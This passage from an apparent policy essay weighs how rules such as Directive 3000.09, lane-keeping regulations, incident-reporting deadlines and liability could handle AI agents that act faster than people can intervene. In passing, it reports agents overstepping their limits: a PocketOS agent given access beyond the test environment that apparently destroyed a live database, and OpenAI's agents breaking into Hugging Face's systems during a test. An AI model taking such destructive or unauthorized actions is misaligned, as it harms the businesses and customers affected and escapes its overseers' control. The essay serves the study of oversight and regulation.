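Directive 3000.09 handles cases where people have only a few seconds to intervene by having them set limits before the weapon acts. PocketOS could have done something similar by giving the agent an access token that worked only in the test environment. The UN rule for lane-keeping cars also works when time is this short, because the car stops itself if the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds.

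Shutdown orders are better suited to emergencies like the Hugging Face break-in, where the intrusion began two weeks after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. But the federal bill would have allowed until 12 July to report that alert, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 29 June.

This assumes that OpenAI would have reported the alert. Its responders had decided that the test could continue, so they might not have considered the alert an incident. A shorter deadline helps only if the rules also specify which warnings count as incidents, and the federal bill's exception for testing would have given OpenAI a reason not to report this one.

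A law meant for cases with the least time to intervene would have to regulate what happens when nobody does. It could, for example, require cloud companies to keep deleted live databases for a week, except for data the owner is legally required to erase sooner. It could also make companies pay for the damage their agents do and let them choose the safeguards. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, and a win for the state would give other developers a strong reason to prevent similar attacks. But a lawsuit can take years, and a small company that has lost its customers' bookings may not be able to wait that long for compensation.
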